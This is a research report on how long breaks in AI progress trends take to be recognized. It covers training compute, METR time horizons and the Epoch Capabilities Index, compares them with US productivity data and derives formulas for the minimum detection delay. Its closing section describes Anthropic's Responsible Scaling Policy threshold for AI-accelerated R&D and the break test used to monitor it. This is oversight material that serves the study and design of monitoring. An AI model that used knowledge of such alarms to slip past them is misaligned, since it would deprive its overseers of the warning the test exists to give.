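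Errors in the human timings seem to affect the growth rate of time horizons less than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), included failed human attempts and accounted for the uncertainty in times based on only one or two people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst could not test whether METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, which would bias the growth rate.

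More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, but Epoch AI's main conclusions in April held under all four ways it prepared the data, including the one designed to correct for this.

### Beyond programming and mathematics

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. It thinks progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

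WeirdML also tests programming, but a single straight line fit its scores best, with no sign of a change in 2024. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not concentrated on. If so, the speedup is limited to the kinds of programming that developers train for.

But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the same benchmark's results into human task lengths, and a single curve also fits them well from June 2023 to February 2026. There is no ground truth to check its human times against, so it adds little to Epoch AI's result.

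Other evidence suggests that progress extends further than the critics allow. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but the trend over time was similar. METR later found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, though the horizons differed widely between fields. Neither comparison tested for a change of pace in 2024.

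The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons forecasters derive from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. His comparison is a strong reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as half a day of a researcher's work, but a few months of data from 2026 can't show whether real work sped up in 2024.

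### Measuring the trend in 2026

METR soon ran short of hard tasks. Its suite had none that took people longer than 30 hours, and few that the best models consistently failed. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee early that year, shows how quickly this happened. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, the longest time horizon would have been somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached more than half that length by February.

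On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

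These results fit Epoch AI's warning about work that is hard to check. But without scores for older models on the same tasks, they can't show whether judgment improved faster after 2024.

Frontier capabilities may have sped up again since 2024, so a trend with a single bend in that year may already be out of date. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose about twice as fast after October 2025 as in the year before.

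## How long did each break take to be recognized?

Growth in training compute sped up between 2010 and 2012, but nobody publicly reported this with figures until seven to ten years later. The two slowdowns in compute went unreported for three to four years, and the 2024 speedup in capabilities for about 16 months. Observers may have become quicker to recognize breaks, but the lags would appear to shrink even if they had not, because a list of known breaks leaves out recent ones that nobody has recognized yet.

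### The four breaks

The table gives the earliest hint of each break, the earliest claim with figures for before and after it, and the earliest statistical dating. Lags are in years. Each lag for the 2010 to 2012 break is given from both September 2012, when AlexNet appeared, and January 2010. For the other breaks, the main figure is the lag from the best estimate of the date, and the figures in brackets are the lags from the two ends of its interval.

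| Break | Date | First hint | First explicit claim | First formal dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute speeds up | 2010 to 2012 (no formal interval) | OpenAI, May 2018: 5.7 to 8.3 | OpenAI, November 2019: 7.2 to 9.8 | None. Sevilla and colleagues compared two dates in February 2022: 9.4 to 12.1 |
| Largest models slow down | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | None found | Lyzhov, April 2021: 3.3 (1.7 to 4.5) | Lohn, 2023: 5 to 6. Epoch AI, May 2024: 6.3 (4.8 to 7.6) |
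| Largest language models slow down | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) | Lohn, 2023: about 3 | Epoch AI, May 2024: 3.9 (2.4 to 5.1) | The same analysis |
| Capabilities speed up | April 2024 (March 2023 to August 2024) | Kwa and colleagues, March 2025: 0.9 (0.6 to 2.0) | Greenblatt, August 2025: 1.3 (1.0 to 2.4) | Epoch AI, December 2025: 1.7 (1.3 to 2.8) |

An older forum post or talk could still turn up and shorten one of these lags.

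The 2018 slowdown shows how much recognition can depend on a single estimate. When Lyzhov published *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a reader replied that an earlier calculation had put DeepMind's AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly on OpenAI's trend line. Lyzhov's figure was 2.0 × 10^23, a twelfth of that. The earlier calculation assumed that each of 600 agents (versions of the program) had trained on 16 chips for 14 days. Lyzhov thought the agents had shared that time, and worked from a later DeepMind paper. Another commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold them, and cut the figure to 6 × 10^22. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, enough to determine whether a slowdown was visible.

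Lyzhov's claim also relied on the old estimate for AlphaGo Zero, as did Lohn's 2023 test, and Epoch AI has since cut that estimate more than 200-fold. Both were right about the direction of the change, but part of the evidence they used no longer holds. If we count only claims whose evidence still holds, the 2018 slowdown took more than six years to be recognized.

Warnings that the fast trend could not last came much earlier. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* credits one to Carey in 2018, and *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes Ben Garfinkel's similar view that progress at that pace was unsustainable. These were predictions about how long growth could continue, so they don't count as recognition of a slowdown that had probably begun by the time Carey wrote.

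The only hint of the 2020 slowdown is Lohn's remark that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models were getting longer. Nobody seems to have tested the largest language models as a separate group before May 2024. Researchers did study the number of parameters in language models. In June 2021, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón reported that parameter counts had begun to double every four to eight months at some point between 2016 and 2018, a lag of roughly three to five years.

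METR's first note on the 2024 break was tentative because it rested on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. Greenblatt gave growth rates for before and after the break, but his figures put most of the change in 2025. If the break came with the first reasoning models in September 2024, each lag in the 2024 row is five months shorter.

### What an out-of-date growth rate cost

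OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time four months after January 2018, Epoch AI's best estimate for the start of the slowdown. Its November 2019 addendum described a modern era "from 2012 to now" in which compute doubled at that rate. OpenAI had added only older systems to the data, so the newest data point was still AlphaZero, from December 2017. The addendum therefore reported a break seven or more years after it happened, and its current growth rate was two years out of date.

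The rate spread within weeks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019), a yearly survey of the field published that December, listed among its highlights that compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. MIT IDE's *2019 AI report tracks profound growth* quoted the line. In a summary of the same report the following March, Wladawsky-Berger (2020) wrote that "AI performance has been doubling every 3.4 months" and had advanced more than 300,000-fold. Those figures were for the computation used in training, and nobody had measured such a gain in performance. Training a system with 300,000 times as much computation does not make it 300,000 times better at any particular task.

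A forecaster who started from the right level in December 2017 and used this rate would have expected compute to grow 133-fold by December 2019. At Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2-fold growth per year for the largest models after 2018, it would have grown about 18-fold.

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser made the most detailed use of the old rate, asking how soon it would make training unaffordable. They priced one petaflop/s-day at about $450, based on the advertised speed and price of Google's chips, which put GPT-3 at $1.65 million. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days, at more than $450 million. If the trend continued at the same prices, the cost of a single training run would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, in October 2022, that of the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson in May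 2023, and US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would slip only to May 2027.

Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They wanted to show that the trend had to break within two or three years, "if it hasn't done so already". Their own numbers suggest that it had. On the day of GPT-3's release, the trend line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 used about 3,600. They also reported that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is a doubling every 4.8 months over the 92 months between the two models. Yet they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3.

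The mistake changed the conclusion. Starting from GPT-3's actual compute and growing 4.2 times a year, the cost of the largest training run would reach the size of the US economy around 2032 at the same prices, more than five years later. Lohn and Musser expected growth in compute to reach a limit within two or three years, so they expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications. They advised that institutions such as the planned US National AI Research Resource should not treat computing power as the main way to support researchers. They also had other reasons for this advice, including the danger of concentrating AI in a few rich laboratories. But the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025.

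The line they extended was even less accurate. It implies a training run of about 5 × 10^30 FLOP in mid-2026, ten thousand times as much as the record holder, Grok 4, used. They were right that the old growth rate could not be sustained, but they expected it to end in the future, when slower growth had already replaced it about four years earlier and would continue for a long time.

### The researchers who made the trend

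Early GPU training and the speech laboratories' switch to deep learning show that the people training the models acted on the 2010 to 2012 change long before anyone described it. In 2018 OpenAI attributed the trend partly to better chips but mainly to these researchers, who repeatedly found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

According to OpenAI, large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs instead of a handful, and splitting the training data across more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers got past that limit with much larger batches of data per training step and with automated searches that train many candidate networks side by side. The people who decided on each step knew what it would cost, so someone knows about a break of this kind almost as soon as it happens.

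Seeing that the whole field had changed pace, however, required collecting figures from many papers, some decades old, and plotting them together. Although OpenAI was training large models, its staff did not do this until November 2019.

Being an insider helped even less with the 2018 slowdown. In May 2018 Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would not continue in the short term. They noted that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so there was plenty of money for further growth. The addendum took a similar view 18 months later. As far as outsiders can tell, no laboratory decided to slow the field down. The slowdown appeared only in the field's total, which combined the effects of many separate budgets and engineering problems, and OpenAI's staff had no better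 view of that total than anyone else.

The 2024 speedup is closer to the 2010 to 2012 case. OpenAI's staff knew they were training a new kind of model before they released o1-preview in September 2024, while outsiders first hinted at a faster trend six months after the release. But even OpenAI could not have known how much the new method would change the trend across the whole frontier, because that also depended on how quickly competitors copied it.

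### Why the lags seem to shrink

Part of the improvement is probably real. Amodei and Hernandez estimated the compute of 15 systems for a single blog post, and nobody extended the series for the next 18 months. Epoch AI now maintains a public database, and METR and Epoch AI score new models as they come out. The 2024 change was also smaller, with record ECI scores rising 1.85 times as fast after it, whereas the slope of training compute more than tripled in the change of 2010 to 2012. Observers found the smaller change sooner, which suggests that regular measurement helped.

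A less encouraging explanation for much of the pattern is that a break can enter the table only after somebody has noticed it. A break from April 2024 with a six-year lag would still be unrecognized in December 2026, so any April 2024 break listed by then must have a lag under 2.7 years. Statisticians call this right truncation.

Suppose that nobody ever became any quicker, and that lags were always spread evenly between one and nine years. By December 2026 the known breaks would look like this:

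| Date of break | Years since then | Share of such breaks already recognized | Average lag among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | More than 14 | 100% | 5.0 years |
| January 2018 | 8.9 | 99% | 5.0 years |
| June 2020 | 6.5 | 69% | 3.8 years |
| April 2024 | 2.7 | 21% | 1.8 years |

The average lag falls by almost two thirds even though the underlying delays never change. For every recognized break from 2024, about four others from that year would still be unrecognized. The even spread of delays is an arbitrary choice, but any distribution with some long lags gives the same kind of decline.

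A fairer comparison gives each break the same amount of time to be recognized. The 2024 break was explicitly claimed within 2.7 years of its best-estimate date, while none of the three older breaks were. This suggests that recognition has become faster. But we can count only the recent breaks that someone has noticed, and everyone may have missed several others.

Several changes since 2024 could become rows in a later version of the table. METR's finding that Anthropic's internal capability index rose faster after October 2025 suggests another speedup. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* instead saw a slowdown in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The commenter wrote that progress on that measure stalled after GPT-4, grew quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The post expects growth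 of the 50% horizon to return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027. The commenter's slowdown would have been hinted at within a year of the break, but it will take longer to settle whether it is a break at all.

The table also leaves out claims that failed. In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues reported a new trend of very large models that had started in late 2015, a lag of more than six years. Epoch AI stopped fitting that trend in May 2024. The 2024 speedup was formally dated only a year ago, so it could still fail the same way. If it does, the shortest lag will be removed from the record.

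Better data also help only the people who use them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 academic papers, dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026, that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For each paper they could score, they compared the models it tested with the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the ECI, or about eight months of progress at the pace since 2024, and it was growing by about four points a year.

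Those eight months overstate the delay somewhat. Some researchers tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already out, more because of cost or access than time. Few papers give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to infer most of them. Among the 746 scored papers that did give a date, the gap was only 3.52 points. Part of any widening in the gap is also expected when the frontier speeds up, because the same delay then covers more points. Still, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole, so a reader who relied on them would learn of a change in pace later than someone watching the index.

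### Two American series with regular data

The US government has published output and productivity figures every quarter since the 1940s, and professional forecasters follow them closely. If irregular data were the main reason for the long lags in AI, changes in these series should have come to light much faster. They did not:

| Change | Date | First hint | Explicit claim or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
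| Productivity growth slows | 1973 | Official forecast cut in early 1974: up to 1 year | Official forecast reaches its new level in early 1979: 5 to 6 years |
| Output becomes less volatile | Early 1984 | Newspaper report in November 1996: 12.8 years | Working paper of 1997, revised in 1998: 13 to 14 years. Journal articles of 1999 and 2000: 15 to 17 years |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1995 to 1997 | Optimistic commentators in 1997: 0 to 2 years | Forecasts jump in early 2000: 3 to 5 years |
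| Productivity growth slows again | 2004 | Warning from a statistical model in 2005, withdrawn in 2006: about 1 year | September 2011 at the latest: about 7 years |

The fall in volatility had the longest lag, although it was large and economists can date it closely. McConnell and Perez Quiros (1998), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, found that the variance of quarterly GDP growth was more than four times as high before 1984 as afterwards, and placed the break in the first quarter of 1984. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, gave a 67% interval for the break date from late 1982 to the third quarter of 1985. They also tested 168 economic series and found a significant break in variance between 1983 and 1985 in about 40% of them.

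The first sign of recognition that McConnell and Perez Quiros quote is a November 1996 *Wall Street Journal* report of an emerging consensus that "the big, bad business cycle has been tamed". They first circulated their paper in 1997 and published it in a journal in December 2000. Kim and Nelson had independently reached the same date for the break in a 1999 article.

Between 1986 and 1994, several economists published studies of whether economic fluctuations had become milder, but they compared the years before the Second World War with the years after it. The break came within the postwar period, so this comparison could not reveal it. OpenAI's first chart had a similar limitation because it began in 2012.

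Productivity differs because forecasters were watching for this kind of change. Edge and colleagues collected the long-run forecasts of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. In early 1970 the Council expected productivity to grow 2.8% a year. It lowered this to 2.4% in 1974, to 2.1% in 1977 and to 1.5% in 1979. By 1977, four years after the slowdown began, it had made just over half of the cut it would make by 1979. Academic economists also began to agree that productivity had slowed only in the late 1970s. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), Kahn and Rich note a widely held view that the delay led policymakers to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and to set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

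In the 1990s the Council's forecast stayed at 1.2% or 1.3% until 1999, then jumped to 2.0% in early 2000. The average in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, rose from 1.7% to 2.4% in the same year. Individual economists revised their estimates on a similar schedule. Robert Gordon, a specialist in productivity, raised his estimate of the trend from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003, although part of the 2000 revision came from new accounting methods.

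Some people said as early as 1997 that productivity growth had picked up. According to Kahn and Rich, they seem to have relied on something other than the productivity figures, which many of them distrusted. They were right, much as Carey was right in 2018 that the compute trend could not last, but others had no way to check their claims. Most economists accepted the faster trend only when productivity held up through the 2001 recession.

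Researchers then took several more years to write up the change formally. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), Kahn and Rich dated it with a statistical model that also used wages and consumer spending, which should follow the same long-run trend as productivity. The journal version of their paper appeared in September 2007 and that of the forecast study in November 2007, a decade or more after the change. Work on AI trends usually appears as a blog post or preprint, which removes this part of the delay.

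Recognition of a break can also be reversed, as happened with the most recent productivity break. In the third quarter of 2005, Kahn and Rich's model began to signal a return to slow growth, but the signal faded after the government revised its wage figures upwards. In November 2006 they called the episode a "false alarm" and put the probability of slow growth below 5%. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) used the same type of model and dated the return of slow growth to 2004. The 2005 signal had therefore been correct, and it came about a year after the break.

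## How much of the delay was unavoidable?

An analyst who had recorded every notable model from 2010 onward would still have needed three to four years to be confident that training compute was growing faster, because individual models vary so much around the trend. OpenAI published the first explicit claim seven to ten years after the change, so more than half of that delay arose because nobody was collecting the figures. The later breaks had much less avoidable delay. These estimates are original to this report and rest on a formula for how soon data can reveal a change in a trend's slope.

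### The shortest delay for a kink

The simplest case assumes that the analyst already knows the old trend line and the date of the possible break. Suppose that r models appear each year, that they scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ, and that the slope changes by Δ at the break. The delay T follows in five steps:

1. Subtract the old trend from every model released since the break. If nothing changed, the remainders average zero. If the slope changed, a model released t years after the break lies Δ × t from the old line on average, give or take σ.
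2. Fit a line to the remainders that starts from zero at the break. Its least-squares slope is the sum of t × y divided by the sum of t², where y is a model's remainder. Later models count for more because they have had longer to move away from the old line.
3. Work out the standard error of that slope, which is its typical error from chance alone. It equals σ divided by the square root of the sum of t².
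4. Add up t². After T years there are r × T models, and t² averages T²/3 over the period, so the sum is about rT³/3. The standard error is therefore σ × √(3/(rT³)).
5. Set Δ equal to z standard errors, where z is the level of confidence the analyst wants, and solve for T:

T = (3z²σ² / (rΔ²))^(1/3)

*Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) reports the same relationship for sensors on machines such as aircraft engines, whose readings start to drift when a part wears out. The main term in its formula for the expected delay is (6b/Δ²)^(1/3) observations, where Δ is the change in slope per observation divided by the scatter, and b is the threshold for raising an alarm. The two formulas agree when b = z²/2.

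The cube root appears because evidence grows with the cube of time. When T doubles, there are twice as many models and the squared gap from the old line is four times as large on average, so there is eight times as much evidence. Extra data therefore shortens the wait very little. Twice as many models per year cut it by 21%, and halving it takes eight times as many. Halving the scatter cuts the wait by 37%. The cube root also limits the effect of errors in the inputs, since getting the number of models wrong by a factor of two changes the answer by only about a quarter.

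### Applying it to the compute speedup

The formula uses data from Sevilla and colleagues, who had 20 models for 2010 to 2016, or about 3.5 a year. Their slopes before and after the break differ by about 0.47 orders of magnitude a year.

The scatter around the trend line is unpublished, but it can be estimated from the reported R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. R² was 0.70 for the 98 models from 2010 to 2022. If the models were spread evenly over those 12 years, a line rising 0.645 OOM a year would produce a variance of 0.645² × 12²/12, or about 5.0. That is 70% of the total, so the other 30% is 5.0 × 0.3/0.7, or about 2.1. The scatter is the square root of that, about 1.5 OOM.

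For z = 2, the delay is

T = (3 × 4 × 2.25 / (3.5 × 0.47²))^(1/3) = 34.9^(1/3) = 3.3 years

For z = 3, the delay is 4.3 years. By then the average new model would have been about 100 times above the old trend, and the analyst would have had only 15 models since the break.

The gap has to be this large because a scatter of 1.5 OOM puts a typical model a factor of about 30 from its own trend line. The speedup would have been even harder to detect for someone who simply read papers as they came out, because the difference in compute between one notable model and the next has a scatter of about 2.1 OOM, while the speedup added only about 0.13 OOM to the average step. Cao and colleagues warn against looking for a slope change in such differences, because subtracting neighbouring observations doubles the variance of the noise and can hide a weak signal completely.

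Even after 3.3 years, there is only about an even chance that the estimated change exceeds two standard errors, because that is its average size at that point. Climate scientists allow for this when they plan monitoring stations. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, require the expected change to be 3.3 standard errors instead of 2, which gives a 90% chance of passing a test at two standard errors. That raises the delay for training compute to 4.6 years.

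### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes more knowledge than anyone had at the time. Each row of this table changes one assumption and gives the delay in years:

| Assumption changed | z = 2 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Scatter of 1.1 OOM, reconstructed from the fit for 2010 to 2016 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Scatter of 1.8 OOM, from Epoch AI's larger dataset | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Old trend estimated from 19 models | 4.5 | 6.1 |
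| Correlation of 0.5 between successive models | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| One usable model a year | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Possible jump as well as a kink | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Growth rate that rises gradually over five years | 5.7 | 6.7 |

The old trend was uncertain because it was estimated from only 19 models over 58 years. If those models were spread evenly, the estimate of the trend's value in 2010 could easily be off by a factor of five, which would make it hard to tell whether new models had departed from the trend.

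Successive models are also not independent, since several can come from one laboratory, as in 2011. Weatherhead and colleagues show that correlation multiplies the time needed to detect a trend by the cube root of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), where φ is the correlation between neighbouring observations. In one of their examples, an environmental trend of 5% a decade takes 16 years of monthly data to detect when the noise is independent, and 23 years when φ is 0.5. They also found that a sudden shift in level, such as one caused by a change of instrument, can add 50% or more to the detection time. The closest equivalent in AI would be a change in how analysts estimate compute.

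If the level can jump at the break, the analyst has to estimate the new line's starting height as well as its slope. *Parametric study of E. coli incidence* (2021) gives the standard error for that case. Its formula has a 12 where the kink formula has a 3, which makes the delay about 1.6 times as long. This estimate uses only evidence from the slope, and a large jump would be visible sooner from the level itself.

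Two further gaps are hard to quantify. First, the formula assumes the date of the break is known. A search over many dates needs a higher threshold, which the z = 3 column roughly allows for. Second, researchers chose the list of notable models with hindsight. An analyst in 2013 who included every recent paper would have had many more small models and probably more scatter.

If several of the unfavourable assumptions held at once, the wait could be nearly as long as the actual lag. But an analyst could also have spotted the break sooner than the formula predicts by following only the largest models, which scatter less, or by checking how many papers used GPUs.

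### Splitting the lag

If growth in compute sped up in January 2010, the basic estimate is that the change could first have been detected between spring 2013 and spring 2014. OpenAI did not explicitly claim a change until November 2019, so about six of the nearly ten years of delay were avoidable. Even in the least favourable row of the table, the change would have been detectable by late 2016, three years before anyone reported it.

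If the break came in 2012, the total lag is more than two years shorter, but the avoidable part hardly changes. A break in 2012 requires a jump of about 1.5 OOM, and a jump can be detected quickly. The average of n models has a standard error of σ/√n, so a jump as large as the scatter (σ) equals two standard errors after four models and three after nine. At 3.5 models a year, that takes between 1.1 and 2.6 years, so about five of the seven years of lag would be avoidable.

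The figures were already available in those years, scattered across published papers. The earliest study of compute trends that Sevilla and colleagues list is OpenAI's from May 2018, and its addendum needed only about ten older systems to show the break. But all the work that Sevilla and colleagues cite to show that more compute leads to better models dates from 2017 or later. In 2014 a researcher had little reason to plot compute rather than the number of layers, the size of datasets or error rates on benchmarks. Part of the avoidable delay was therefore the time it took to realize that compute mattered, which better record keeping would not have shortened.

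### The later breaks

By the same formula, later observers seem to have wasted much less time. For the slowdown among the largest models, the scatter is about 0.7 OOM and the slope fell by about 0.22 OOM a year. The number of models each year that rank among the ten largest at release is a guess, so the table uses a range of five to 20. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scatter comes from the errors of Epoch AI's bent-line fit, and about seven models a year have set records since April 2024.

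| Break | Scatter | Slope change a year | Shortest delay, z = 2 to 3 (years) | First explicit claim (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute speeds up, 2010 to 2012 | 1.5 OOM | 0.47 OOM | 3.3 to 4.3 | 7.2 to 9.8 |
| Largest models slow down, 2018 | 0.7 OOM | 0.22 OOM | 1.9 to 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Capabilities speed up, 2024 | 3.3 points | 7.2 points | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.3 |

In 2021, Lyzhov claimed a slowdown about as early as the data allowed, although he was helped by an estimate for AlphaGo Zero that Epoch AI has since cut. Most of the three-year delay between his claim and Epoch AI's formal test was avoidable. A perfectly attentive observer could have recognized the 2024 speedup about half a year earlier.

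These two rows understate the minimum delay because they assume analysts already knew the old trends, which were short. The frontier trend before 2018 covered about eight years, and only six record-setters came before the 2024 bend. Analysts who also had to estimate those trends would have needed longer than the table gives, so the actual lags look even closer to the minimum.

### Speed against false alarms

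Lowering the threshold of any rule for spotting breaks can make it faster, but it also produces more false alarms. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) cautions that trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of methods for finding changes as data arrive, gives an example in which a detector needs 60 observations to register a shift in an average, while a quicker setting would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. Sixty observations take two months to collect with daily data, but 17 years at 3.5 models a year.

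A stricter threshold delays the detection of a kink much less than that of a jump. Raising z from 2 to 3 reduces the chance that a single test on unchanged data passes the threshold from about one in 22 to one in 370. It lengthens the delay by 31% for a kink, but makes it 2.25 times as long for a jump, because evidence for a jump grows only in proportion to time.

But an analyst who repeats the test after every new model has many chances of a false alarm. Engineers therefore set the threshold by the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Cao and colleagues calculated that, in one set-up with 100 sensors, doubling the run length from 5,000 observations to 10,000 requires raising the threshold only from 46.3 to 47.6, which lengthens the expected delay by about 1%.

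A factory can check such a false alarm rate against experience. But at 3.5 models a year, collecting 5,000 observations would take more than 1,400 years, so anyone watching AI trends has to estimate the rate by simulation.

### Simulated speedups

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, ran such simulations in November 2025. They generated artificial histories in which model capabilities rose steadily and then, from a chosen date, rose faster. Their example had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks that became steadily harder. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they kept only scores that were not close to zero or perfect. They then estimated each model's capability from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the leading models. They counted a speedup as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

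A doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months when every model sped up and the noise was moderate. Speedups in every model were detected 27% faster than speedups in only a quarter of them. Noise affected the delay most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made the delay 4.1 times as long on average.

The kink formula gives nearly the same answers. An eightfold increase in noise should make the delay 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long. With 60 models a year and the scatter of 0.05 units that the paper gives as an example, the formula gives a delay of 1.4 to 2.5 months for a doubling, depending on z and the starting slope.

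A fourfold speedup changes the slope three times as much as a doubling, so it should take about half as long to detect. In the simulations it took only slightly less time, which surprised Ho and colleagues. Their detection rule may be the reason, since it is based on the ratio of the slopes and doesn't account for how uncertain each slope is.

That rule probably also explains the false alarms. On artificial histories with no speedup, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Just after any candidate date, the new slope is estimated from only a handful of models, so it can easily be twice the old one by chance. A threshold measured in standard errors would require a larger ratio when there are few models, but the rule uses a fixed one.

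Suppose one in ten of the periods an analyst checks contains a real doubling, and the method finds all of them. With a 38% false alarm rate, 1,000 checks would produce 100 real alarms and 342 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be correct. With the lowest rate, 14%, the share rises only to 44%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible speedups for further study, and they call it fairly ad hoc. They suggest borrowing better tests from research on sequential detection.

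A fixed ratio can also miss real changes. When they ran the method on actual data, it found a bend in April 2024 and a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards, just short of their threshold of 2. Under their rule, this did not count as a detection, even 19 months after the estimated break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, published the following month, reported the same bend as a real speedup after comparing it with a straight line. If the simulations also used a threshold of 2, about half of the estimates for a true doubling would fall below it, however much data the analyst had.

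### Why real breaks are harder to find

The simulations used a realistic amount of data, about 60 models a year with about seven benchmark scores each. The actual dataset was similar, with 179 models, mostly from 2023 onward. In other ways, the simulated conditions were more favorable than the real ones.

In the artificial histories, progress followed a straight line until the break. The real index climbed steeply until GPT-4 and then stalled for a year, which makes the old slope hard to estimate and the date of the change even harder. The simulated noise also followed a normal distribution, in which extreme outliers are very rare, but three of the four statistical tests that Ho and colleagues ran rejected the idea that real models scatter this way. Simulated scores are also available immediately, whereas real models can wait months for outside testing, and developers may train them for the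 benchmarks that analysts use.

The sharp kink may be the most generous assumption. Ho and colleagues note in their summary that real speedups might be more continuous and would need methods built for that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for when AI developers should tighten their safeguards, including one based on the pace of AI progress. It points out that a continuous speedup may never register as a break unless the baseline period is fixed. If growth gets 20% faster every year and an analyst always compares it with the year before, the ratio stays at 1.2, even though the pace more than doubles in four years.

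## What happened when a developer used a break test as an alarm?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the results of a break test on its own models since April 2026. The first result showed a bend toward faster progress, and results from later models confirmed most of it. It is much harder to establish whether AI itself caused the faster progress, and outsiders can't check the best evidence because Anthropic has withheld it.

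### The threshold and the slope ratio

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists capabilities that the company considers dangerous. One is the ability to speed up AI research, because each model could then help build a better one sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model's abilities and risks, gives the threshold in force that April. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it causes "dramatic acceleration of (e.g., doubling) the pace of AI progress", provided this happens "for reasons related to the automation of AI R&D".

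Earlier versions of the policy tied each threshold to a fixed package of safeguards. Since February 2026 the policy has required Anthropic to state whether it has crossed a threshold and to publish an assessment of overall risk. If it has crossed one, it must show in that assessment that its safeguards keep the risk low.

Anthropic included the condition about causes because a company's models can improve faster for ordinary reasons, such as more staff or more compute, and it did not want those to set off the alarm. It also does not treat a doubling of each researcher's output as a doubling of progress, since extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

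Anthropic therefore uses its break test mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if overall progress has not sped up, AI is unlikely to have sped it up. This reasoning can fail, because AI could be making up for a slowdown in hiring or compute. If the test does find a speedup, Anthropic investigates whether AI caused it and whether higher scores mean a faster pace of research.

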